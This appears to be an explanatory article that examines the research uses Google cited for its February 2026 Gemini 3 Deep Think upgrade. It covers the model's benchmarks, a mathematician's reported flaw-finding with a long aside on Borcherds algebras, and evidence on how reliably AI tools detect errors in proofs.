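# The Research Uses Google Presented with the February 2026 Upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think

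## What Google released and what it showed

Gemini 3 Deep Think is a slow reasoning mode of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. It does far more computation on a question than Gemini does for an ordinary reply, so users usually wait a few minutes for an answer. Google first put the mode into its Gemini app in August 2025 and released a major upgrade on 12 February 2026. In its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google presented the upgrade as a tool for working scientists and engineers, citing benchmark scores and the experience of three early testers: a mathematician at Rutgers University, a laboratory at Duke University and an engineer at Google.

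### How the mode works

A language model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and each token takes computation to produce. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply. The computation a trained model uses while answering is called inference-time compute, and the simplest way to increase it is to let the model write more steps.

Deep Think can use far more reasoning tokens than Gemini 3 Pro, the ordinary model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, examined the December 2025 version. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on one puzzle and Deep Think used 138,000, about 1,400 times as many. The puzzle evidently did not need that many, and the same researchers noted that slower modes tend to write at length even when the task does not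 require it.

Besides reasoning at length, Deep Think pursues several lines of thought at once, whereas an ordinary reasoning model follows one (though it may double back). Google's fullest explanation is in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (August 2025), which covers the mode's first version, on Gemini 2.5. According to Google, the model generates many ideas in parallel, considers them together, and may revise or combine them before it settles on an answer. *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (TechTalks, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics problem in which one line of reasoning might try a proof by contradiction while others try Rolle's theorem or Newton's inequalities. The model could then merge whatever proves useful.

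Google also used new forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs, to encourage the model to use the longer reasoning. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a technical summary from Google's AI laboratory, this training could draw on more theorem-proving and multi-step reasoning data, and the developers also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems.

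Beyond this, Google has disclosed little. TechTalks complained that the company gave no details of the reinforcement learning algorithm, which appeared to be the key component. Google's descriptions also omit how many parallel lines of reasoning the system runs, how they exchange results, how it chooses a final answer, and how much computation it uses for a question in the app. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) introduced the December version and again explained it, in one sentence, as parallel reasoning over several hypotheses. The February announcement adds nothing about the mechanism, so it is only a reasonable assumption that the upgrade works the same way.

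Google gives no compute figure for any of its testers' results. This matters because the name "Deep Think" covers systems that use very different amounts of compute. The version that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took hours on hard problems. The faster version released to subscribers that August reached only bronze level in Google's own evaluation. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, plotted the January 2026 version's scores against inference-time compute. As compute grew, its score rose to about 90% on a test of olympiad-level proofs, and rose unevenly from zero to about 38% on PhD-level exercises. Both plots have a logarithmic compute axis, so each further step to the right multiplies the compute used.

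Extra computation does not help with everything, either. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a later model card from Google DeepMind, reports that in cybersecurity tests the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once the evaluators took cost into account. Even with a large compute budget, the mode showed no higher capability.

### Access and naming

Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a consumer plan, could use the upgraded mode in the Gemini app from the day of the announcement. The plan cost $250 a month when *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* (Li, 2025) covered the previous version; by November 2026 it started at $100, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Google also offered Deep Think for the first time through the Gemini API, which lets other software send requests to the model, but only to selected researchers,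 engineers and enterprises, who had to register their interest. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* identifies this as an early access program on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI developers. *Gemini Takes the Lead* points out that Deep Think is separate from the low, medium and high reasoning levels that developers with ordinary API access could set.

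These terms made independent testing harder. A subscriber could type in a few problems by hand, but anyone who wanted to run several hundred and count the errors would in practice have needed API access, which required Google's approval.

The upgrade also goes by two names, which both refer to the Deep Think mode running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google announced it on 12 February as Gemini 3 Deep Think and released Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new general model, a week later. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes that model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, lists the February scores under the newer name.

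Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced the Argon model in October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Argon*) and the Carbon and Neon models in November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

### The uses

Outsiders can check some of Google's examples much more fully than others. The table includes the research results that Luong and Mirrokni described on 11 February, the day before the release.

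| Who | Task | Reported result | Form of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Carbone, Rutgers University | Review a technical mathematics paper | A logical flaw that peer reviewers had missed | A paragraph in Google's announcement |
| Wang Lab, Duke University | Improve a method of crystal growth | A recipe for thin films larger than 100 micrometers | A paragraph in the announcement |
| Anupam Pathak, Google | Speed up the design of physical components | No outcome in the text | A sentence in the announcement |
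| No named user | Turn a sketch into a 3D-printable object | A file for the printer | A short passage in the announcement |
| No named user | Interpret complex data | No outcome in the text | A clause in the announcement |
| Google researchers and academic experts | Open problems in mathematics, computer science and physics | Four open questions solved autonomously; progress on 18 problems with experts | Two papers, which Luong and Mirrokni summarize |

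Only the last row comes with papers, and they cover systems somewhat different from the one subscribers got in the Gemini app on 12 February. For the mathematics, the researchers used Aletheia, an agent they had built around Deep Think that checks and revises its own candidate solutions. For the 18 problems, they used what they call an advanced version of Deep Think. Google picked the testers' examples, and it has not said how many people tried the upgrade or how often it failed them.

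### The benchmark scores

The rest of the evidence in the announcement consists of scores on standard tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Deep Think scored 84.6%, which the ARC Prize Foundation verified. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions from many fields, it scored 48.4% without tools and 53.4% with web search and code execution. Google put its rating at 3455 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site that uses the Elo scale known from chess. Deep Think scored 50.5% on *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a set of problems that expert researchers built in condensed matter theory, the physics of how large numbers of particles behave together in solids and liquids. On the 2025 science olympiads for school students, it scored 81.5% in mathematics,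 87.7% on the physics theory problems and 82.8% on the chemistry theory problems. Google says all three results are gold-medal level.

Most of Deep Think's gain over the older Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 comes from the new underlying model. The product page compares the mode with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, so the new model accounts for 46 percentage points of the gain and the mode for 7.5. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, the mode added four points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.4%. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions that involve images, it added one point, from 80.5% to 81.5%. The Decoder had already inferred from the small gain over Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU-Pro that the upgrade favored abstract reasoning over visual processing, although Google advertises the product with a sketch.

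None of these figures is a good guide to how the mode will do on a researcher's own problem. Google says research problems often lack "clear guardrails or a single correct solution" and have messy or incomplete data. Benchmark problems, by contrast, are stated precisely and have known answers, because the scoring depends on both.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the CMT-Benchmark score of 50.5% as "pass@8", which ordinarily means that a model gets eight attempts at each problem and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. A model would therefore score about 50% if it always solved half of the problems and never solved the others, or if each attempt at every problem had an 8.4% chance of success,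 since 1 − 0.916⁸ is roughly 0.50. The success rate of a single attempt must lie between about 8.4% and 50%, but Google has not published it. Scoring this way also requires an answer key, and a physicist without one would have to work out which of eight conflicting answers, if any, was correct. Google used Gemini to judge the answers on this test.

The other evaluations were stricter in this respect. The Codeforces rating comes from one attempt at each of 222 problems of medium difficulty or above, taken from contests between April and October 2025. For the mathematics olympiad, Google averaged four runs over the six problems and had independent experts assess the answers. For physics and chemistry, it averaged eight runs and again used Gemini as the judge, and human experts confirmed the gold-medal level.

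Even a strictly graded contest is a poor proxy for research, because olympiad problems call for ingenuity with a fairly small stock of techniques, while research mathematics draws on a vast literature. Luong and Mirrokni warn that where training data is scarce, models often have only a superficial understanding of advanced subjects and make things up. Their plots show scores falling from about 90% on olympiad proofs to about 38% on PhD-level exercises, and even those exercises have known solutions. A high olympiad score is therefore a weak guide to performance in Carbone's field, where Google says very little training data exists.

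ARC-AGI-2 should be the exception, since its designers wanted puzzles nobody could prepare for. Each puzzle follows its own rule, and at least two people with no special training solved each one. However, the 84.6% score comes from the "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles, which the foundation does not publish but has sent through AI companies' commercial interfaces, with some risk of leakage. Chollet and colleagues also found signs that models had become familiar with the format. ARC's data represents each color as a number, and the foundation's test prompts contain only the numbers, without mentioning ARC or colors. Yet the December version of Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's code. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material. They believe such familiarity helps models solve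 the puzzles, but could not say by how much.

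## The flaw found in a mathematics paper at Rutgers

Lisa Carbone, a Rutgers mathematician and early tester of Deep Think, studies infinite-dimensional algebras of symmetries. In Google's three-sentence account, she used the model to review "a highly technical mathematics paper", and it found a subtle logical flaw that human peer reviewers had missed.

Google did not name the paper, say who wrote it, or explain the flaw. It also did not say what Carbone asked the model, how many attempts she made, whether the model wrongly flagged other passages, or whether the mistake affected a main theorem or only a side remark. The paper may not have been her own, since mathematicians also review other people's work.

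According to a machine-written summary of a Google DeepMind video, Deep Think rejected Proposition 4.2 of a draft and gave three reasons, and this led to a simpler claim that could be proved. None of these details appear in Google's announcement, and the summary may misreport the video.

If the summary is right, the problem was more serious than the word "flaw" suggests. When a proof has a gap but the statement is true, the author can repair the proof and keep the statement. Replacing the proposition with a simpler one suggests that the original was false, or at least that nobody saw how to prove it. The three reasons would matter too, because an expert can check reasons more directly than a bare verdict.

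### Had the paper passed peer review?

Google says the flaw had already passed through human peer review before the check. According to the summary, however, Carbone checked the draft before submitting it to a journal, which is normally before peer review begins.

Both could be true if a journal's referees had read an earlier version and missed the flaw. The authors might then have withdrawn the paper, or the journal might have rejected it, and Carbone could have run the check before submitting it elsewhere.

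Google may also have used "peer review" loosely, to mean comments from colleagues. Mathematicians often show each other drafts. In *Imaginary reflections and discrete symmetries in the heterotic Monster*, for example, Carbone and Paquette (2022) thank two colleagues for helpful comments and a careful reading. Such a reading can be thorough, but no editor commissions it and nobody has to approve the paper.

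Or one of the accounts may be wrong. The program could have misinterpreted the video, or Google's writers could have misunderstood Carbone. The announcement and the video could also be about different papers.

It isn't publicly known what kind of review the paper had been through, and this affects how impressive the result is. If referees had approved it for a journal, Deep Think caught a flaw that they had missed. If a few colleagues had looked at a draft, Deep Think did what one more careful colleague might have done, which is useful but much less surprising.

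### Kac–Moody and Borcherds algebras

The flaw is unknown, but Carbone's recent papers show what kind of mathematics she works on and where arguments in it can go wrong.

The rotations of a sphere form a Lie group, a collection of smoothly varying symmetries that can be performed one after another. Every Lie group has a Lie algebra, which describes its infinitely small motions. The algebra is easier to calculate with, because one can add its elements and multiply them by numbers. It also has a bracket, written [*x*, *y*], which measures how much the order of two motions matters. For matrices, the bracket is *xy* − *yx*.

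A basic example is sl₂, the algebra of 2×2 matrices whose diagonal entries add up to zero. Three matrices generate all the others by addition and scaling. The matrix *e* has a 1 in the top right corner, *f* has a 1 in the bottom left corner, and *h* has 1 and −1 on the diagonal, and all their other entries are zero. Their brackets are [*h*, *e*] = 2*e*, [*h*, *f*] = −2*f* and [*e*, *f*] = *h*.

A Kac–Moody algebra consists of several interlocking copies of sl₂. Each algebra has a generalized Cartan matrix, a table of whole numbers with a 2 on the diagonal for each copy. The other entries, which are zero or negative, determine how the copies interact. Some of these matrices produce the finite-dimensional algebras that mathematicians have long understood, and the rest produce infinite-dimensional ones. Two copies are enough for an infinite-dimensional algebra, such as H(3), whose matrix has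 the rows (2, −3) and (−3, 2). *A Magnus group construction for a class of Borcherds algebras* (Carbone and Jurisich, 2026) uses H(3) as a starting point.

Mathematicians organize such an algebra by its roots, which are labels for its pieces. In H(3), the two generators *e*₁ and *e*₂ have the simple roots α₁ and α₂, and their bracket [*e*₁, *e*₂] has the root α₁ + α₂. The matrix gives each root a squared length. Both simple roots have squared length 2, and the product of α₁ with α₂ is −3, so the squared length of α₁ + α₂ is 2 + 2 + 2(−3) = −2. A root is real if its squared length is positive and imaginary if it is zero or negative. So α₁ + α₂ is imaginary, although α₁ and α₂ are both real.

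In a Kac–Moody algebra, every simple root is real, and imaginary roots appear only as combinations of simple roots. Richard Borcherds dropped this restriction in the 1980s by allowing zero and negative numbers on the diagonal of the matrix. The resulting Borcherds algebras can have imaginary simple roots. Carbone and Jurisich construct such an algebra by adding one imaginary simple root to H(3), which gives a matrix with the rows (2, −3, −1), (−3, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, −2).

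The most famous Borcherds algebra is the Monster Lie algebra, named after the Monster, an enormous finite group of symmetries. It has one real simple root and infinitely many imaginary ones, including 196,884 of squared length −2 and 21,493,760 of squared length −4. These numbers are also coefficients of the modular function *J*, a central object in number theory. In 1979, John Conway and Simon Norton conjectured that the Monster and functions of this type are systematically related, an idea known as Monstrous Moonshine. Borcherds used the algebra to complete the proof in 1992.

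These algebras appear in string theory, which treats particles as vibrating strings and is one candidate for a quantum theory of gravity. In her overview of the field, *Symmetries of Borcherds algebras*, Carbone (2026) credits Jeffrey Harvey and Gregory Moore with first noticing Borcherds algebras among the symmetries of the heterotic string, one version of the theory. Natalie Paquette, Daniel Persson and Roberto Volpato later built a family of models in which the Monster Lie algebra and related algebras appear as symmetries.

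In these models, space has a single dimension, curled into a circle. A closed string has a momentum along the circle and a winding number, which counts how often it wraps around. Each root of the Monster Lie algebra is a pair of whole numbers that matches a string's momentum and winding number. Reflecting the algebra in its real simple root swaps the two numbers. A second reflection, in an imaginary simple root, swaps them and reverses both signs. Carbone and Paquette showed that this second reflection corresponds to a combination of time reversal, mirror reflection of space and T-duality, a known symmetry of string theory that exchanges momentum and winding.

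Google described Carbone's subject as the structures physicists need to reconcile Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. The connection is real, but this description overstates it. A world with one dimension of space and one of time is a testing ground for ideas, not a model of the universe. Carbone lists as an open problem whether the algebra's generators have any physical interpretation in the string model.

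### Why a group is hard to build

Carbone wants a group to go with each of these algebras, because a group contains the full symmetries and the algebra only their infinitely small versions. The usual bridge from one to the other is the exponential series. For an element *x*, write ad *x* for the operation of taking the bracket with *x*, so that (ad *x*)(*y*) = [*x*, *y*]. The corresponding full symmetry is then

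exp(ad *x*) = 1 + ad *x* + (ad *x*)²/2 + (ad *x*)³/6 + …

In this field, an infinite sum of operations is usually justified by showing that only finitely many terms give a nonzero result when applied to any given element. In *Prosummability in Kac–Moody groups*, Ali, Carbone and colleagues (2026) call such a series summable. Forgetting to check this condition can easily lead to a convincing but false proof. The example below illustrates this mistake, but it is not the flaw that Deep Think found, which Google has not disclosed.

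Take sl₂ and apply exp(ad *e*) to *f*. The first bracket is [*e*, *f*] = *h*. The second is [*e*, *h*] = −2*e*. The third is [*e*, −2*e*] = 0, because the bracket of anything with a multiple of itself vanishes, and all later terms vanish too. So (ad *e*)³*f* = 0, and

exp(ad *e*)(*f*) = *f* + *h* + ½(−2*e*) = *f* + *h* − *e*.

Ordinary matrix multiplication confirms the answer. The exponential of *e* is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying *f* by it on the left and by its inverse on the right gives the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), which is *f* + *h* − *e*.

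Now take a free Lie algebra on two elements *x* and *y*. "Free" means that *x* and *y* satisfy no relations except those that hold in every Lie algebra. Apply exp(ad *x*) to *y*. The first bracket is *xy* − *yx*, and the second is *xxy* − 2*xyx* + *yxx*. After *n* brackets, the result contains the word with *n* copies of *x* followed by *y*, and no other term can cancel it. So (ad *x*)ⁿ*y* is never zero, and the series

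*y* + [*x*, *y*] + ½[*x*, [*x*, *y*]] + …

never ends. The shrinking coefficients do not help. Each term has one more *x* than the last, so the terms cannot merge into a finite expression, and an element of the algebra is by definition a finite sum. The formula that was correct in sl₂ no longer gives an element of the algebra.

Both situations occur in the Monster Lie algebra, which makes the mistake tempting. Carbone proves in her overview that every generator *e*ᵢ whose diagonal entry is not zero belongs, after rescaling, to a copy of sl₂. This holds even if the entry is negative and the root is therefore imaginary. Within that copy, the exponential series stops after three terms, as above. An author might then mistakenly write that exp(ad *e*ᵢ) is a well-defined symmetry of the whole algebra.

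This conclusion is true for a real simple root, but for a different reason. The definition of the algebra includes relations that force repeated brackets to vanish. In H(3), for instance, (ad *e*₁)⁴*e*₂ = 0. The definition has no such relation for an imaginary simple root. Two generators from different imaginary simple roots of the Monster Lie algebra behave like the free *x* and *y*, so the series never ends. A referee who knew the Kac–Moody case well might miss the error, because the sentence would be correct there for every simple root.

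Kac–Moody algebras also have imaginary roots, and the exponentials of the corresponding root vectors cause the same trouble. Mathematicians can avoid these exponentials because the real root vectors generate the whole algebra, but the real root vectors of a Borcherds algebra do not. Carbone, Jurisich and Murray (2023) point out in *A Lie group analog for the Monster Lie algebra* that if they kept only the elements whose exponentials behave well, the infinite-dimensional Monster Lie algebra would yield nothing larger than GL₂, the group of invertible 2×2 matrices.

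One remedy is to enlarge the algebra to include certain infinite sums, which produces what mathematicians call a completion. The infinite series above has just one term for each number of *x*'s, so every part of the answer is known even though the series never ends. Ali and colleagues call a series pro-summable if ignoring everything beyond any chosen cutoff leaves a finite calculation. They prove that the exponentials of positive imaginary root vectors are pro-summable.

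Ali and colleagues complete only the positive side, because if infinite sums could run in both the positive and negative directions, a bracket of two such sums could produce infinitely many contributions to the same piece, with no defined total. For some of the spaces they consider, they cannot define the negative half of the group. The rule that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents fails because the order of multiplication matters. The product of exp(*x*) and exp(*y*) is the exponential of *x* + *y* plus corrections that begin with ½[*x*, *y*], and dropping the corrections gives a different group element.

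Carbone and her colleagues have tried several ways around these problems. The 2023 paper defines a group for the Monster Lie algebra by listing generators and the relations between them. That group does not act on the algebra itself, although some of its subgroups do. Carbone and Jurisich take a class of Borcherds algebras that split into a Kac–Moody or finite-dimensional part and two free parts. They turn one free part into a group of power series whose variables do not commute, called a Magnus group, and let the group *G* of the well-behaved part act on it. An element of the combined group is a pair (*n*, *g*), with *n* a power series and *g* from *G*, and two pairs multiply by the rule

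(*n*₁, *g*₁)(*n*₂, *g*₂) = (*n*₁ · *g*₁*n*₂*g*₁⁻¹, *g*₁*g*₂).

To make this work, they have to show that the action of *G* turns each power series into another of the permitted kind, and that the result does not depend on which variables they chose. Both claims sound routine, and a paper of this type contains dozens like them.

### Looking for the paper

None of these papers credits Deep Think in versions dated January 2026 or earlier. Carbone and Jurisich do not mention AI, and neither does Carbone in her overview. Ali and colleagues thank three mathematicians for comments and explanations. Carbone and colleagues thank other mathematicians and the institutions that hosted them, but no AI system.

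The number 4.2 does not identify the paper either. In the preprint by Ali and colleagues, Lemma 4.2 gives the standard formula for multiplying exponentials. In the one by Carbone and Jurisich, it is a result about simple roots taken from a 1998 article. Both lemmas come from older literature, so neither looks like the simpler claim that replaced a failed proposition. Carbone's overview mentions a Proposition 4.2, but it is in a paper by Scott Carnahan that she cites. Numbering can also change between drafts, and authors do not have to say who or what found a mistake they removed before publication.

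The paper remains unidentified and may not be public. Outsiders therefore cannot read the proposition, judge whether the objection was correct or subtle, confirm that the new claim is true, or find out what form the peer review took. Models sometimes report errors in correct passages, so the value of finding this error depends partly on how many false alarms came with it, a number Google does not give. Google has disclosed more about a comparable case, an error that cryptography experts had missed. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that this case appears in Google's research papers.

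When a paper is named, outsiders can check even small errors in it. In one family of examples, Carbone and Jurisich give certain building blocks the dimension *j* + 1, while Carbone's overview lists only *j* basis elements for the same blocks. The relevant entry in the matrix that both papers print is −(*j* − 1), which makes the dimension *j*, so the first figure is too large by one. This is not a subtle logical error, and nothing connects it with the flaw Google described. But anyone with the two preprints can check it in a few minutes, while outsiders cannot check the flaw Google advertised.

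### How scarce is the training data?

Google's remark that the field has "very little existing training data" makes the result sound more impressive, because a model that was trained on few similar papers must rely more on reasoning than on memory. The remark's accuracy depends on how narrowly one defines the field.

Borcherds algebras as a whole have a substantial literature. Carbone's overview cites 38 works dating back to 1976, including textbooks and long research monographs. Borcherds introduced the general theory in 1988. *The Work of R.E. Borcherds*, a 1998 survey, already describes his character and denominator formulas and their use in proving the moonshine conjectures. These formulas generalize basic tools of Kac–Moody theory. The literature is small compared with that of calculus or linear algebra, but a model trained on mathematical papers could have learned a good deal from it.

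The literature on groups for Borcherds algebras is much smaller. Carbone and colleagues wrote that before their work, the only such group for an infinite-dimensional Borcherds algebra was one Borcherds constructed for a close relative of the Monster Lie algebra. Carbone's overview cites three papers for later constructions, and she is an author of all three. If the flawed paper was on this topic, Google's description is fair.

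Even then, finding the flaw may not have required much specialized knowledge. To catch the mistake in the example above, a reader needs the definition of a free Lie algebra and the habit of checking whether a series ends, both of which textbooks cover. A reviewer who knows algebra broadly can often spot a step that does not follow, even in a paper she could not have written.

The model may also have been trained on a correction of the error before Carbone asked it to look for one. Authors often post a preprint and later replace it with a corrected version, and both versions may have been online before Google collected its training data. Ruling this out would require knowing which paper it was.

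## How reliably a model finds errors in proofs

One success like Carbone's is not enough to estimate how many errors a model misses or how many of its objections are wrong. Google has published much more about other proof-checking work with Deep Think, and several research groups have measured how well AI models find errors.

### How the check works

Suppose a user gives the model a whole machine learning paper and asks it to look for errors. The paper contains the sentence "The loss is continuous and never negative, so some setting *x* minimizes it." The loss measures how badly a system performs, and here it depends on one adjustable setting.

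The model first restates the claim with its conditions: for every continuous function *f* on the real numbers that is never negative, there is an *x* with *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*y*) for all *y*. It then tries to derive this, but the textbook theorem guarantees a minimum only on a closed, bounded interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 10 inclusive, and the claim isn't restricted to such an interval. So the model looks for a counterexample and tries *f*(*x*) = *e*⁻ˣ. This function is continuous and always positive, but *f*(*x* + 1) is smaller than *f*(*x*) for every *x*, so it has no minimum.

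Before reporting an error, the model should criticize its own objection. An objection that the minimum doesn't exist fails if the third page of the paper restricts *x* to the numbers from 0 to 10. If the paper has no such restriction, the report can give the author both the counterexample and the missing condition.

Luong and Mirrokni recommend asking for a proof or a refutation in the same request, which they call balanced prompting, to guard against confirmation bias. A model told only to prove a statement may well produce a plausible proof even if the statement is false.

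Checking a long paper takes more organization because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, including its own reasoning. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Deep Think that divides the work among agents, each a model with its own task. One agent groups the pages by theme and assigns more computation to the harder groups. Other agents each check one group in depth, with the full paper available for reference. A last agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented theorems and references.

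A model can go wrong at any stage of checking a proof. If it overlooks a restriction in the paper, it will refute a claim the paper never made. It may also report a gap where a specialist sees an obvious step. Jayaram and colleagues report that users' most frequent complaints included false claims that a correct argument was wrong, misread PDF files and outdated knowledge. They say they have dealt with the last two problems but are still working on the false claims. Self-criticism doesn't catch every error, since a model that misread a definition once may misread it again when it reviews its objection.

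Models also miss errors, often by accepting a difficult claim without testing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a single request, failed to catch a false statement in a paper on dual Banach spaces, a topic in functional analysis. The full system constructed a counterexample to the statement, which invalidated the paper's main theorem.

### A fatal gap in a cryptography preprint

The best documented case is in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026), one of the two papers behind Google's announcement of 11 February. It concerns a preprint by the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev on succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARGs).

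A SNARG is a very short proof that a computation is correct. A phone could send a heavy calculation to a cloud server and check the server's short proof without redoing the work. Cryptographers have long wanted to base SNARGs on learning with errors, the problem of recovering hidden numbers from linear equations that contain small random errors. Most experts believe this problem is hard even for quantum computers. In what would have been a breakthrough, Guan and Yogev claimed to have built a SNARG on this assumption for all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

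Their construction uses random numbers to compress a long proof into a short digest, which they call a shadow. Write *S*(π, *r*) for the shadow of a proof π computed with the random value *r*. Now take two valid proofs, π₁ and π₂, that look the same in the part under inspection. The preprint's definition required

*S*(π₁, *r*) = *S*(π₂, *r*) for every *r*.

The construction achieved this only for almost every *r*. Cryptographers call the stronger property perfect consistency and the weaker one statistical consistency.

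Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose *r* is 128 bits long and the two shadows differ for only one in 2⁴⁰ values (about a trillion). Someone who picks *r* at random will almost never hit a bad value, but there are 2⁸⁸ of them, and an attacker can search for one. The security proof relied on each proof having a single well-defined shadow, which the definition was supposed to guarantee. With a bad value, an attacker could break the link between proof and shadow and forge a valid-looking argument for a false statement.

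Woodruff and colleagues found the gap with a Google-internal model and an elaborate prompt. They write that simply asking a model to check a proof often produces a superficial review or invented errors. Their prompt told the model to write an initial review of only errors and possible improvements, then criticize that review by verifying each derivation and discarding objections without substance. The model then had to revise the review, criticize it again, make sure it covered the whole paper, including the appendices, and write a final version. It could call a proof complete only if it had verified every step. Otherwise it had to describe the result as partial progress and tag each gap or unproven assumption.

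The researchers then sent the objection to two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin. Both reviewed the preprint and confirmed that the gap was fatal to the main theorem. They also noted that the model's review contained some less relevant objections. Guan and Yogev accepted the finding and added a note in red to their preprint saying that the proof of the main theorem has a gap. They later wrote the account of the episode with Woodruff.

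This is much better evidence than Google gave for Carbone's case, since the preprint is public and its authors agree that it was wrong. But it is only one success, and there is no count of the irrelevant objections that came with it. The error was also of a kind that a model is well suited to find, because finding it meant comparing a definition with a construction a few pages later, and a reader who trusts the definition may never do that.

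### The trial at STOC 2026

Google had tried this approach on many more papers before the February upgrade. In November 2025, authors preparing submissions for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, could send them to an early version of the Paper Assistant Tool, which ran on an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to STOC's *Experimental Program*, the aim was to help authors improve their papers and find technical mistakes before the final deadline. Woodruff assured authors in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that taking part was optional and that the committee choosing the papers would not see the reviews.

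Each author received a summary of the paper, a list of minor corrections, and a list of possible mistakes, often tied to particular lemmas. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff reported in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (2025) that authors had opted in with more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. In the survey afterwards, 97% of respondents found the feedback helpful.

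Google ran a second trial in January 2026 at ICML, a large machine learning conference, where the tool reviewed about 4,500 papers. Jayaram and colleagues published these survey results for the two trials:

| Authors' answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found it very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found that it made the paper clearer | 85.1% | 87.0% |
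| Judged the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Learned of a substantial gap in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |

The helpfulness ratings are hard to interpret, partly because the published figures conflict. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR, two machine learning conferences that later offered the tool, reported that 94% of STOC participants found it helpful. For ICML, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues reported in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 73.3% of 869 respondents, or about 637 people, found it very or mostly helpful. The other report's figure, 90.7% of 733, is about 665 people. The 733 therefore cannot simply be a subset of the 869, and the two reports must have counted the answers differently.

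About 14 of the STOC respondents, counted in the last two rows of the table, learned of a theoretical problem that took them more than an hour to fix. Vijay Vazirani, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, said the tool had found a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm, which he repaired in time. Another author described an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it added seven or eight pages of technical content. STOC's reviewers rarely check every proof in full, so some of these errors would probably have been published.

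In the STOC survey, 56% of respondents judged their feedback at least mostly factual, but 44% did not. Jayaram and colleagues regard the 56% as a strong positive result, which is reasonable for this audience because authors know their own proofs and can often dismiss a bad objection quickly. A journal editor or a student would find the same feedback much harder to use.

A survey also cannot measure how many errors the tool missed, because the authors don't know about those either.

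### Tests on known errors

To measure how many errors the tool misses, Jayaram and colleagues tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, a collection of papers with mistakes serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The 26 papers contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) with a single request, and the full tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). Another model graded the reports against the known errors, and one of the researchers checked each grade.

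The gain from the extra computation is large, but the test is so small that each error accounts for more than three percentage points. The errors were also public, so the model may have been trained on the corrections, as it may have been in Carbone's case. The researchers gave no false-alarm rate. They conclude that the papers' authors would have caught nearly all of the errors with the tool, which assumes they would have recognized the right objection among all the others.

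*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports how many mistakes a different AI checker found and how often its flags were right. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in papers, and the checker found 60% of them overall and 66.7% of those in mathematics and formulas. They also ran it on 60 published AI papers, examined all 316 passages it flagged, and found real mistakes in 263 (83.2%). Most of these mistakes were minor. Human reviewers considered 86 of them substantive, or 27% of the flagged passages.

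Planting errors gives researchers as many test cases as they want, but nobody knows how well planted errors resemble natural ones. For *FLAWS* (2025), a test with 713 pairs of papers and errors, language models were told to insert errors that undermine a key claim without leaving obvious traces. Models may still find it easier to spot the kinds of errors that models generate. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a smaller test, with 100 errors planted in 10 papers, and acknowledges the same uncertainty. That test measures only the share of errors found, although its designers had seen models raise illogical or fake objections.

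False alarms can make a checker useless. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three freely downloadable models by giving them the full text of articles from eight journals and asking whether each article had "clear errors". Google's Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of articles in six of the journals. A checker that answers this way will catch nearly every flawed article, but its answers barely help distinguish flawed articles from sound ones. These models are much weaker than Deep Think, so their rates do not apply to it.

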